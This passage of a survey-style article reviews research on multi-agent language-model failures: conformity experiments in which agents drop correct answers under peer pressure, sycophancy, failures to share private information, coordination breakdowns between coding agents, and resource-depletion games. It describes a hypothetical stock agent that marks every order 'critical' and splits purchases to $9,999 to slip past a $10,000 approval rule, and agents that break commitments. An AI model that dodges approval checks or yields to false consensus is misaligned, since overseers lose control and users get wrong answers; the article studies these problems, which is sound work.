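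Some shared errors come from the test itself. Two of the hardest questions in the Colombian law test concerned a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another had an answer option that contradicted itself. An agent with access to legal databases could look up the resolution. But five agents using the same faulty database could all be wrong, and comparing their base models would not reveal why.

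Agents in one organisation also have different instructions, tools and information, which may make their errors more or less alike. They take many steps, and each output can become another agent's input. Tieman and Markou suspect that shared biases could compound this way, but they tested only single answers and left agents and tool use to future work. A correlation measured on exam questions is therefore a good reason to test a team of agents, but it can't show how often the team will fail.

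In the fraud example, fraudsters search for weaknesses and will repeatedly use any wording that works, a difficulty that an average over test questions doesn't capture. A blind spot that affects one test case in a thousand could then account for most of the fraud that gets through.

Reid and colleagues suggest giving all five agents the same test transactions, including new kinds of fraud, and measuring how similar their answers are. The testers must also know which transactions are fraudulent, because agents that are all right also agree. Where nobody knows the right answers, Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which is to ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. But the check misses the error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject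 the true one.

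## Peer-pressure experiments: how agents give up correct answers

Conformity bias can lead a group of agents to a wrong answer even when some of them start out right, whereas agents that share a blind spot are wrong before they exchange any messages. Reid and colleagues imagine a consulting firm that asks a panel of agents to plan a product launch. One agent argues early for an aggressive social-media campaign, and the others go along with it. None of them develops the case for trade shows or business partnerships, which would have suited the market better.

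### From Asch's lines to language models

Researchers test for conformity with a method from psychology. In 1951 Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The task was easy, but each volunteer sat with a group of actors who answered first and sometimes all named the same wrong line. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that volunteers went along with the group about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the correct answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

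The version for language models has three steps:

1. The model answers a question alone. Researchers usually keep only the questions it gets right.
2. They show it the question again, along with answers from several peers who all choose the same wrong answer. The researchers write these answers in advance.
3. The model answers again.

The conformity rate is then

(correct answers switched to the peers' answer) / (answers that were correct alone).

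Some studies count a switch to any wrong answer, which gives a slightly higher rate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, used this design on four small models and added a control in which the peers' wrong answers were scattered at random. Adding more of these peers made little difference to the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, but its accuracy fell sharply when the peers all gave the same wrong answer, so the agreement mattered more than the extra text. The models were also more likely to conform on questions where they had been less confident.

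In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested how peers' track records affect conformity. Across five large models, six wrong peers overturned 23.5% of correct answers in a single round. When the peers had answered earlier questions correctly, the figure rose to 31.3%, and for GPT-4o it rose from 24.4% to 37.9%. Part of this rise could be good judgement, since a good record is a reason to trust a peer.

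In another test, peers who had been wrong in earlier rounds gave the right answer. The models abandoned their own correct answers 47.2% of the time, apparently because they had learned to distrust the group. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, although rejecting the group's answer is closer to the opposite.

### How often models give way

In the largest of the recent studies, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (August 2026), Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models on three sets of questions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions without answer options. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer for the peers' wrong one.

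| Peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority with one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, answer only | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers who express certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers who give a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

The models gave in to their peers most often on SimpleQA, where they couldn't check an answer, such as the date of an obscure event, by working it out again as they could a sum. Peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty, though Zhu and colleagues had found the reverse in their smaller models.

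Conformity varied widely between models, from 1.8% to 83.7% on MMLU. More accurate models conformed less on the multiple-choice questions, but the number of parameters made no difference.

Some of the switches may be harmless, because a model that guessed correctly has little reason to keep its answer. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at correct answers that models had kept when faced with one wrong peer. When faced with four wrong peers, the models still gave up 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, so lucky guesses explain only part of the effect.

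A September 2026 study by Soffer and colleagues found less conformity than the August study, even though it used seven peers. The 12 models it tested, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, adopted the group's wrong answer 13.3% of the time across nine tasks. The two studies used different tasks and models, so neither figure is a general rate for language models.

They mainly wanted to know whether it matters who the peers are. They labelled the seven peers as members of the tested model's own group or of another group, and changed nothing else.

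| Grouping | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| "Blue" or "Green", assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Labelling the peers as models of the same family raised conformity by about three points. The increase was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. Labelling the peers as models of another family roughly halved conformity, while the label "human" made no significant difference. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the prompt described the peers as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when it described them as lacking that status.

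### Sycophancy and the growth of a false consensus

The sycophancy that Reid and colleagues link to conformity probably comes partly from training. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. A model trained to agree with its user may well agree with its peers too.

This may not be the whole explanation. Soffer and colleagues point out that the training rewards a model for pleasing the person it is answering, while a peer is only a third party. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found in *Not Just RLHF* that models from four families yielded to peers before any of this training, and that the training partly reduced the problem. Zhu and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions conformed less. A model that no longer flatters its users may therefore still give in to other agents.

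Whatever its cause, conformity can reinforce itself. Suppose one of five agents makes a mistake and persuades a second. The third agent now faces two wrong peers, and if it gives way, the fourth faces three. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, the conformity rate on MMLU doubled when the number of wrong peers rose from one to four. The group can end up unanimous even if most of its members had doubts. The same can happen in a vote if agents see each other's ballots.

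Telling a model that everyone agrees can add to the pressure. In one test in *Not Just RLHF*, a model read several anonymous opinions in favour of a wrong answer and gave way on 35.75% of questions. With a closing line declaring a consensus, it gave way on 81%. An orchestrator that summarises a discussion as "all agents agree" could have a similar effect on the next agent that reads the summary.

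In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) studied how errors spread among six live agents running on Llama and Qwen models of different sizes. A user endorsed a wrong answer, each agent judged it alone, and the agents then saw each other's verdicts over several rounds. Their accuracy fell as the discussion went on. But the user's claim appeared in every round, so the peers were not the only source of pressure.

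The researchers then told each agent how sycophantic its peers were, based on a separate test. The final majority verdict was 10.5 percentage points more accurate than without this information, and influence shifted from the small Llama models to the more reliable Qwen ones. Ranking the models by sycophancy only requires comparing each model's answers with and without a user's opinion in the prompt, so it doesn't need an answer key.

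### When changing an answer is rational

A critic could object that these experiments count good reasoning as a failure. If several competent colleagues disagree with you, you should become less sure of your answer, especially if they reached theirs independently.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. An agent is 70% sure of A. Two peers, each right 70% of the time, both answer B.

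- The agent starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A.
- A peer answers B with a probability of 0.3 if A is right and 0.7 if B is right. An independent answer of B therefore multiplies the odds by 3/7.
- After the first peer, the odds are 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, so the agent should be 50% sure of A.
- If the second peer worked independently, the odds become 1 × 3/7 = 3/7, and the agent should be 3/(3 + 7) = 30% sure of A.
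- If the second peer simply copied the first, it would have answered B whichever answer was right. Its answer multiplies the odds by 1, and the agent should stay at 50%.

The difference grows with the size of the group. If an agent is 90% sure of A and four such peers independently answer B, its confidence in A should fall to about 23%. If three of those peers copied the fourth, its confidence should fall only to about 79%, so it should keep its answer.

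The objection is partly right, because the model doesn't know that the researchers chose questions it had answered correctly and peers that are wrong. Even a perfectly rational agent would sometimes switch and add to the conformity rate. The 22.8% in the August study is a good measure of how often a wrong group does damage, but not of how often a model reasons badly.

Other results are harder to defend as good reasoning. The model adopted wrong answers from peers in its own colour group about four times as often as from peers in the other group, even though the labels "Blue" and "Green" carry no information about who is right. Agents from one model family also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between families, but the models in Soffer and colleagues' tests gave more weight to agreement within a family.

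An agent that gives up its own answer to agree with the majority makes the majority larger without adding any evidence, just as an agent that copies a peer's answer does. An agent that joins the discussion late usually can't tell which votes are independent.

### Resistance and receptivity

A low conformity rate is not enough to show that an agent handles disagreement well, because an agent that ignored its peers even when they were right would have a perfect score. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measure both resistance and receptivity. Resistance is how often a model keeps a correct answer when its peers all give the same wrong one. Receptivity is how often a model that got the question wrong alone adopts the correct answer when its peers all give it.

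| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% | 94.3% |

On SimpleQA the models accepted almost any correction, but they also lost most of their correct answers.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, June 2026) measured how often four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters abandoned correct answers and corrected wrong ones after seeing their peers' answers. The baseline was a group of six peers in which three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. With this group, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. They abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all six peers were wrong, but corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six were right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead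 than to correct.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. The mixed group already favoured the right answer, so a unanimously correct group had less room to improve on it. Comparing the two unanimous groups gives 62.9% and 51.5%, a much smaller gap. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that peers who give no reasons may not help it understand its mistake.

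Hussain and Nielbo's larger models showed the reverse pattern. On MMLU, they switched 59.6% of their wrong answers to match correct peers, but only 22.8% of their correct answers to match wrong peers. Correction was also easier on the other two datasets. The claim in Qu and colleagues' title therefore doesn't hold for language models in general. Their study does show another danger, that agents with different wrong answers can converge on one. When six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models changed 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to match it.

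Hussain and Nielbo tested six remedies on both measures. The table shows the changes on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate: one peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question distillation: a short summary replaces the repeated answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered persona: the prompt describes the model as an independent thinker | +4.5 | −9.5 |
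| Anchored reconsideration: the model may change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection: the model double-checks its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Reasoning first: the model works through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five remedies all trade off resistance and receptivity. When the researchers plotted one against the other, these five and the untreated models fell close to a straight line on each set of questions. Their explanation is that the model has only its own answer and its peers' answer to go on. An instruction can make it favour one or the other, but the model still can't tell from the conversation which is correct.

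Reflection reduces agents' receptivity to correct peers about twice as much as it increases their resistance to wrong ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if agents that are right face a wrong group at least about twice as often as agents that are wrong face a correct one.

Reasoning can avoid the trade-off between resistance and receptivity because it gives the model new evidence. On MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. On subjects that depend on memory, it made no clear difference to either. Hussain and Nielbo drew this distinction after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. However, an independent rater who knew only the sorting rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

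In the smaller models that Qu and colleagues tested, step-by-step reasoning cut the share of correct answers that they gave up when the group was wrong from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made them less willing to accept corrections. The models had written out their reasoning before they saw their peers' answers, and they may have kept following it when it was wrong. Hussain and Nielbo expect a database search or another tool to work better, because the result wouldn't depend on the model's own reasoning, but they haven't tested this.

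### Changing how the group discusses

An organisation can also change the discussion by having every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, as Soffer and colleagues recommend. They did not measure the effect, but peers can't influence an answer that an agent gives before hearing from them.

In Qu and colleagues' experiment, a wrong group overturned most of the models' correct first answers, even though those answers stayed visible in the conversation. Recording first answers is therefore not enough to make agents keep them. The system has to count the answers agents gave before seeing the group's, or at least investigate when an agent changes its answer. If it counts only those first answers, it loses any corrections the discussion would have produced.

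Appointing a dissenter reduces conformity less reliably. Zhu and colleagues found that a dissenter with a different wrong answer clearly reduced conformity in the two models that conformed most. In Hussain and Nielbo's larger test, the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero, and 14 of the 23 models did worse on MMLU. A dissenter with the correct answer helped much more, lowering conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA.

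Even a correct dissenter may not reduce conformity if it is heavily outnumbered. Soffer and colleagues replaced one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one. When all seven belonged to the tested model's own group, conformity barely changed, from 16.7% to 16.4%. When the correct peer came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. An organisation can't guarantee that a dissenting agent will be right, so it would do better to give one agent its own source of evidence than to instruct it to disagree.

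Reid and colleagues suggest rotating the speaking order so that the same agent doesn't always set the direction. The peer-pressure experiments don't test this, because the model under study always answers after its peers. The loan experiment by Bajaj and colleagues showed that order can matter a great deal. But rotation only changes which agent has the most influence and doesn't stop the others from following it.

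Shortening the history helps modestly. When Weng and colleagues cut the number of earlier rounds from five to one, Llama 3 70B lost 33.9% of its correct answers instead of 44.4% with peers it had reason to trust, and about 63% instead of 69.9% with peers it had reason to distrust. Clearing the history also removes information about which peers are reliable, so it suits groups that have no good way of judging one another's records.

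### Live agents and leading commercial models

Most of these results come from experiments with scripted peers, which let researchers control exactly what a model sees. But scripted peers can't reply and usually give no reasons, so the tested model can't question or persuade them. A live discussion might expose a bad argument, or a fluent agent might make a wrong answer more convincing than a multiple-choice letter alone does.

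The wrong answers are also artificial. On the multiple-choice questions, Hussain and Nielbo used a fixed formula to choose which wrong option the peers would support, whether or not it was plausible. Real agents tend to make believable mistakes, and agents with similar training may find the same mistake believable, so the experiments could understate conformity. They could overstate it for agents that can look up the answer or run a program to check it.

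Agents also seem to give up correct answers in live debates, where their peers are real. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that copies of one model often did worse on hard questions after debating than a single model did alone. They attribute this partly to sycophancy between the agents. They also cite work by Wynn and colleagues in which debate lowered accuracy even when strong models outnumbered weak ones, because agents switched from correct to incorrect answers.

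Nearly all the models in these studies have openly available weights, and many are small. Weng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a closed commercial model, but it is old. In October 2026 Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found conformity in all six of the much newer models they tested: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon.

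The task was to choose a word to complete a sentence, such as one about soup that was surprisingly good despite looking plain. The researchers first asked each model to fill the blank 100 times and noted its favourite word. They then asked it to choose between that word and a less favoured one, both alone and after invented participants had all picked the less favoured word.

| Word the ten participants chose | Average rise in how often the model chose it |
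|---|---|
| Another word the model often used itself | 49 points |
| A word close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

For words the models already used, the rise ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five participants had almost the same effect as ten.

Choosing between two suitable words is a matter of taste, so these shifts don't show that the models would give up correct facts. In the last row, the models almost never accepted a word that changed the sentence's meaning, which is mildly reassuring. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group might still lead a model far from its original answer through small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

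## Divided-information tasks: how agents misjudge what others know

Agents in an organisation usually know different things, unlike those in a peer-pressure experiment, which all face the same question and see each other's answers. For example, the personnel agent has the list of new staff, while the IT agent knows how many laptops are in stock. To work together, each needs some idea of what the other knows, what it needs to be told and how it will react.

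An agent without this theory of mind may not realise that another agent has the tool it needs, so the task stalls. It may also fail to share a useful fact, as in the failed phone logins that Cemri and colleagues recorded.

In the retail example from Reid and colleagues, the agents misjudged each other's reactions. A sales agent sent its forecast of a 300% surge in demand for game consoles to the inventory and pricing agents at the same time. The inventory agent ordered stock as if the price would stay the same, but the pricing agent raised it, so the consoles went unsold.

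### Hidden profiles

In psychology, the hidden-profile task is a standard way to study groups whose members know different things. Every member gets some shared facts that favour a wrong option, along with some private facts. The right option becomes clear only when the group pools the private facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 such tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four agents choose a place of refuge. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and that East Town has a shelter with volunteers. North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one of these facts:

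- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

Together, the first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. The researchers don't tell the agents that their information differs.

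They record each agent's choice before and after the discussion. As a control, they give single agents all the facts to check whether the model can solve the task.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2–21.7% | 30.1% (average) | 80.7% (average) |
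| Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best model), 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Discussion helped most groups, but they still did much worse than one agent with all the facts. People also fell short, though by less than GPT-4.1 did. Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents tended to benefit less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven. However, the researchers had only five tasks for each of the larger sizes.

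To find out where the discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could therefore combine the facts but had failed to bring them up.

Telling the agents about the problem only partly solved it. On the three tasks in the table, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% accuracy when told that their information differed, and 46.7% when told to share everything. A fixed procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised accuracy to between 73% and 80% for three models. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because GPT-4.1 started from 3.7% on these tasks but scored 32.1% on the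 58 four-agent tasks.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to reason about what others might know but haven't mentioned. Conformity may also be a cause, since some groups quickly agreed on the option that the shared facts favoured. Instructing one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent roughly doubled accuracy, to 49.2%. But the same instruction cut the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9% to 30.6%, so early agreement can't be the only cause.

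Newer models do much better on these tasks. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *BASIS* that Qwen3.8-27B scored 67.4% on HiddenBench and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 71.5%, compared with the 2025 average of 30.1%. They ran the tasks themselves, so differences in method may explain part of the improvement.

### Two coding agents and one program

A hidden-profile task ends in a single choice. When two agents edit the same program, each must also anticipate what the other will change.

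*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks. Two agents each add a different feature to their own copy of a program, and they can message each other at any time. Software then merges the copies and tests both features. With agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both features worked in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that built both. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

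Messages made the agents' edits less likely to clash, but they didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one run, they divided the lines successfully but never discussed the values their two features had to share.

The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

- **Expectation (42%):** one agent clearly announced its work, but the other carried on as if that work would not exist.
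- **Commitment (32%):** an agent broke a promise, or made one that its partner had no way to check.
- **Communication (26%):** the agents failed to exchange what they needed, for example because one left a question unanswered.

Expectation failures come closest to a deficient theory of mind. The software put each message directly into the partner's next prompt, so the partner had the information and failed to use it. But this could also count as ignoring a message, which Reid and colleagues class as a communication failure. The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 runs.

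*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that changes what the agents know about each other. Two developers each give an agent a request without knowing about the other. In a simplified example, one wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants an option to sort it in reverse. Each agent may rewrite the same line in a way that works on its own but loses the other's change.

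Some of the 155 pairs of requests conflict like this. In the others, the two pieces of code must fit together, for example by using the same format for data passed between them. The table shows how often the combined program met both requests on the 85 pairs that the researchers tested with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8.

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Code that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
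| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% |
| The second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Each knows that another agent is at work | 26% | 60% |
| They can also exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Each also sees the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Knowing that a partner existed made no significant difference. Messages helped a little at best. The most successful of four messaging arrangements reached 32% on conflicting requests. Seeing the partner's request helped far more, although the prompt in that arrangement also told the agents to solve both problems together. In 15% of those conversations, one agent did both jobs while the other withdrew.

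The agents with a message channel usually discussed the right part of the program. They reached a concrete agreement in 59% of the conversations about conflicting requests. But they left about a third of messages unread and read only 21–23% before their first edit. In this test, agents had to check for messages themselves, and most did so only at the start and end of their work. Mediratta and colleagues therefore attribute much of the problem to when agents read messages and whether they act on them.

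Both coding tests deliberately use tasks whose parts interact, so they don't show how often such clashes arise in ordinary programming. They also give each agent a complete request. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a hidden profile by dividing the evidence needed for a repair among private workspaces. It separately scores fixing the fault, following the approval process and respecting each owner's restrictions.

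### Forecasting what another agent will do

Team results are only indirect evidence of what an agent expects, so Reid and colleagues suggest having every agent write a one-sentence forecast of what each other agent will do before each action. A monitor then compares the forecasts with what happens. In the retail example, the inventory agent might expect the pricing agent to cut prices to attract more buyers. If such forecasts were wrong across many simulated surges and supply delays, the company would know about the problem before it ordered any consoles.

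A high share of correct forecasts can mislead, however. If the pricing agent raises prices in nine surges out of ten, an agent that always forecasts a rise will be right 90% of the time without considering the situation at all. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, propose a stricter test for an assistant that negotiates with a person. The assistant gives the probability p that the person will accept an offer, and its error is the Brier score:

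(p − Y)²

Y is 1 if the person accepts and 0 otherwise, and a lower score is better. The assistant must also beat two simpler forecasters, one that ignores the conversation so far and one that ignores the offer. The same score would work for the retailer. If the price rose, an inventory agent that had given the rise a probability of 20% would score 0.64, and one that always answered 90% would score 0.01.

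Researchers rarely run such tests with people. Jiang and Wang audited 113 works and found only two whose main evaluation compared a forecast with a real person's response to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen. Neither involved a language model. Most of the others tested something else, such as whether the system reached its goal, and a system can do that without accurate forecasts.

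An early system that scores forecasts about other agents is the one that Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built for simple video games. In one game, players collect resources that stand for rock, paper or scissors, then challenge each other. The agent works as follows:

1. It stores what it has seen, what it did and what it won or lost.
2. From this record, a language model writes a hypothesis about the opponent, such as "always plays rock".
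3. The model uses the new hypothesis and the best earlier ones to make separate predictions of the opponent's next move.
4. After the move, each hypothesis earns a reward r of 1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The hypothesis has a value V, which changes to V + 0.3(r − V).
5. When a hypothesis reaches a value of 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it until the value drops below that level. If none qualifies, the agent uses the newest.
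6. The model sees the highest-valued hypotheses when it writes the next one, so it can refine them.

If a hypothesis starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise its value to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which is high enough to pass. One wrong prediction then drops it to 0.23. The agent therefore needs consistent evidence before it relies on a hypothesis, but quickly abandons one when the opponent changes strategy.

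In the rock-paper-scissors game, the agent roughly broke even or lost until a hypothesis passed the threshold, then won consistently. Across 30 scenarios in four games, it beat the other language-model agents in most cases. Versions that didn't score their hypotheses did worse. GPT-4 sometimes identified an opponent's strategy by reasoning alone, but not reliably.

These results support checking guesses about other agents against their behaviour, but they come from games with few possible moves and opponents that the games' designers supplied. A pricing agent could respond to a surge in many more ways, and a company might not get enough similar surges to test a hypothesis four times.

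### Whether it helps to think about other agents

A simpler approach is to instruct agents to consider what the others know and think when communicating and acting. When Ruan and colleagues added this instruction, both models' HiddenBench scores rose by about eight percentage points, to 75.3% and 79.2%. Their scores on AgentWebBench, a second test with divided information, rose by four to five points.

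The comparison agents had no such instruction, so some of the gain could come from thinking longer or from the hint that other agents know different things. A related experiment by the same researchers has a better control, though it concerns people's beliefs. In each of its 390 cases, a user asks for help based on a mistaken belief. One home cook, for example, tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5 for its solutions when the prompt asked it to infer the user's beliefs and background first, and 26.0 when the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

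Giving models beliefs and backgrounds taken from other cases lowered their scores, so the content mattered as well as the extra text. But every request in this test was based on a mistake, and a question about the user's beliefs pointed the model towards that mistake. The benefit could be smaller in ordinary work, where many requests contain no such mistake.

Agents may gain more from information about a partner than from trying to predict what it will do. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, found that coordination improved mainly when agents had structured information about their partner's current state. Asking them to predict the partner's next action did not reliably improve coordination further.

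Prediction can make coordination worse if an agent misjudges how far ahead its partner is thinking. Suppose the inventory agent expects a price rise and orders only a few consoles, while the pricing agent expects a huge order and keeps the price low. The shop sells out at once and loses most of the profit from the surge, because each agent assumed the other would not think ahead. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that mismatches in this depth of reasoning impair coordination. Its remedy is an agent that estimates its partner's depth of reasoning from earlier rounds and uses that estimate to predict what its partner will do.

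### Separating theory of mind from other causes

A team's failure doesn't by itself show that its agents have a poor model of one another. The retailer could investigate by first giving both jobs and all the facts to a single agent. If that agent also fails, the task may simply be too hard for the model. If it succeeds, the company could return to two agents and make these changes in order:

| Change | Likely cause if the agents now succeed |
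|---|---|
| Let the two agents exchange messages | They had no channel |
| Automatically give each agent the other's instructions and data | Their messages left out something important or came too late |
| Tell the inventory agent that the pricing agent will raise the price | It had the evidence but couldn't work out what the other agent would do |

Only the last result would be clear evidence of a poor theory of mind. If the agents still failed, the likely cause would be weak planning, such as not understanding how a higher price affects demand. The forced disclosure in HiddenBench and the shared requests in the coding test resemble the second change. Their large effects show that missing information explains much of the loss, but not why the agents failed to offer or request it. A poor idea of what others know could be one reason.

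Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, ran an experiment closer to the third change. Six models read accounts of simulated household tasks in which agents had seen different events, then answered questions about where each agent believed objects were. The models also coordinated the agents in 40 tasks, first unaided and then with a correct list of the agents' beliefs.

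| Model | Beliefs identified correctly | Tasks completed unaided | Tasks completed with beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 95.0% | 100.0% |

The list clearly helped Qwen3.5-27B, so misjudging beliefs was part of that model's problem. The two smaller models still failed most tasks. Qwen3.5-9B answered 99% of simple questions correctly when it had the list, but in 35 of the 40 tasks it kept exploring and never assigned any work to the agents. The three strongest models' results changed by one or two tasks each, too few to show an effect.

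These belief questions resemble the usual story-based tests of theory of mind. In a typical test, somebody leaves the room before another person moves an object, and the model must say where the absent person thinks the object is. In the household tasks, most models that did badly on the belief questions also coordinated badly, perhaps because they were weaker in general. Among the strong models, belief scores were a poor guide to coordination. Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged more than a quarter of the beliefs but completed about as many tasks as Gemini, which misjudged almost none.

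An agent can also know what others believe and still plan badly. In a second test, five agents with different knowledge of one another's calendars had to schedule five meetings. Claude Opus 5.5 identified all the agents' beliefs correctly, but it found the best schedule for someone with those beliefs in only 67.9% of matched cases. An organisation choosing models for a team would therefore learn more from a trial task with divided information than from a story test.

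## Games and markets: how agents with different goals harm a shared outcome

An agent can predict another agent perfectly and still damage their shared work if the two have different goals. Reid and colleagues illustrate such mixed motives with two agents at one retailer. The stock agent must keep products available whenever customers order them, while the cash agent must keep as little money as possible tied up in unsold goods.

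The trouble starts when one product occasionally sells out:

1. The stock agent orders more, to keep three months of supply in reserve.
2. The cash agent sees money going into slow-moving goods and delays the orders.
3. The stock agent marks every order "critical" to get it through at once.
4. The cash agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for any order above $10,000.
5. The stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999.

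The retailer loses its bulk discounts. It runs out of some products when the delays work and overstocks others when the urgent orders get through. Yet both agents can meet their targets, and neither has misread a number or a message. The retailer wants what both agents are pursuing, but neither target includes the harm that one agent does to the other.

### Five agents and one lake

Researchers often study this conflict with a commons, a resource that everyone in a group can use and the group can exhaust. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish and five agents fish in it. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit.

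If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and grow back to 100, so the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each tries to catch 12 tonnes, the stock after regrowth falls to 80 and then to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tonnes but can take only 8 each, which empties the lake.

| Monthly catch per agent | Total after 3 months | Total after 4 months | Total after 12 months |
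|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tonnes | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| 12 tonnes, while the fish last | 32 | 32 | 32 |

A manager who compared the two groups after three months would prefer the one that had just destroyed the lake.

One greedy agent can cause a collapse. If four agents each take 10 tonnes a month and the fifth takes 12, the stock falls to 96, 88, 72 and then 40 tonnes, less than the 52 tonnes they would take in the fifth month. By then the greedy agent has caught 48 tonnes and each of the others has caught 40. The greedy agent keeps all of its extra catch, while all five share the loss of the fish that the extra catch would have produced.

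In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested language models on this problem in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents running on the same model shared a lake, a pasture or a river for up to 12 months. The same arithmetic governed all three resources. Each month the agents privately chose how much to take, saw what the others had taken and then talked. The researchers ran each model five times on each resource.

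| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
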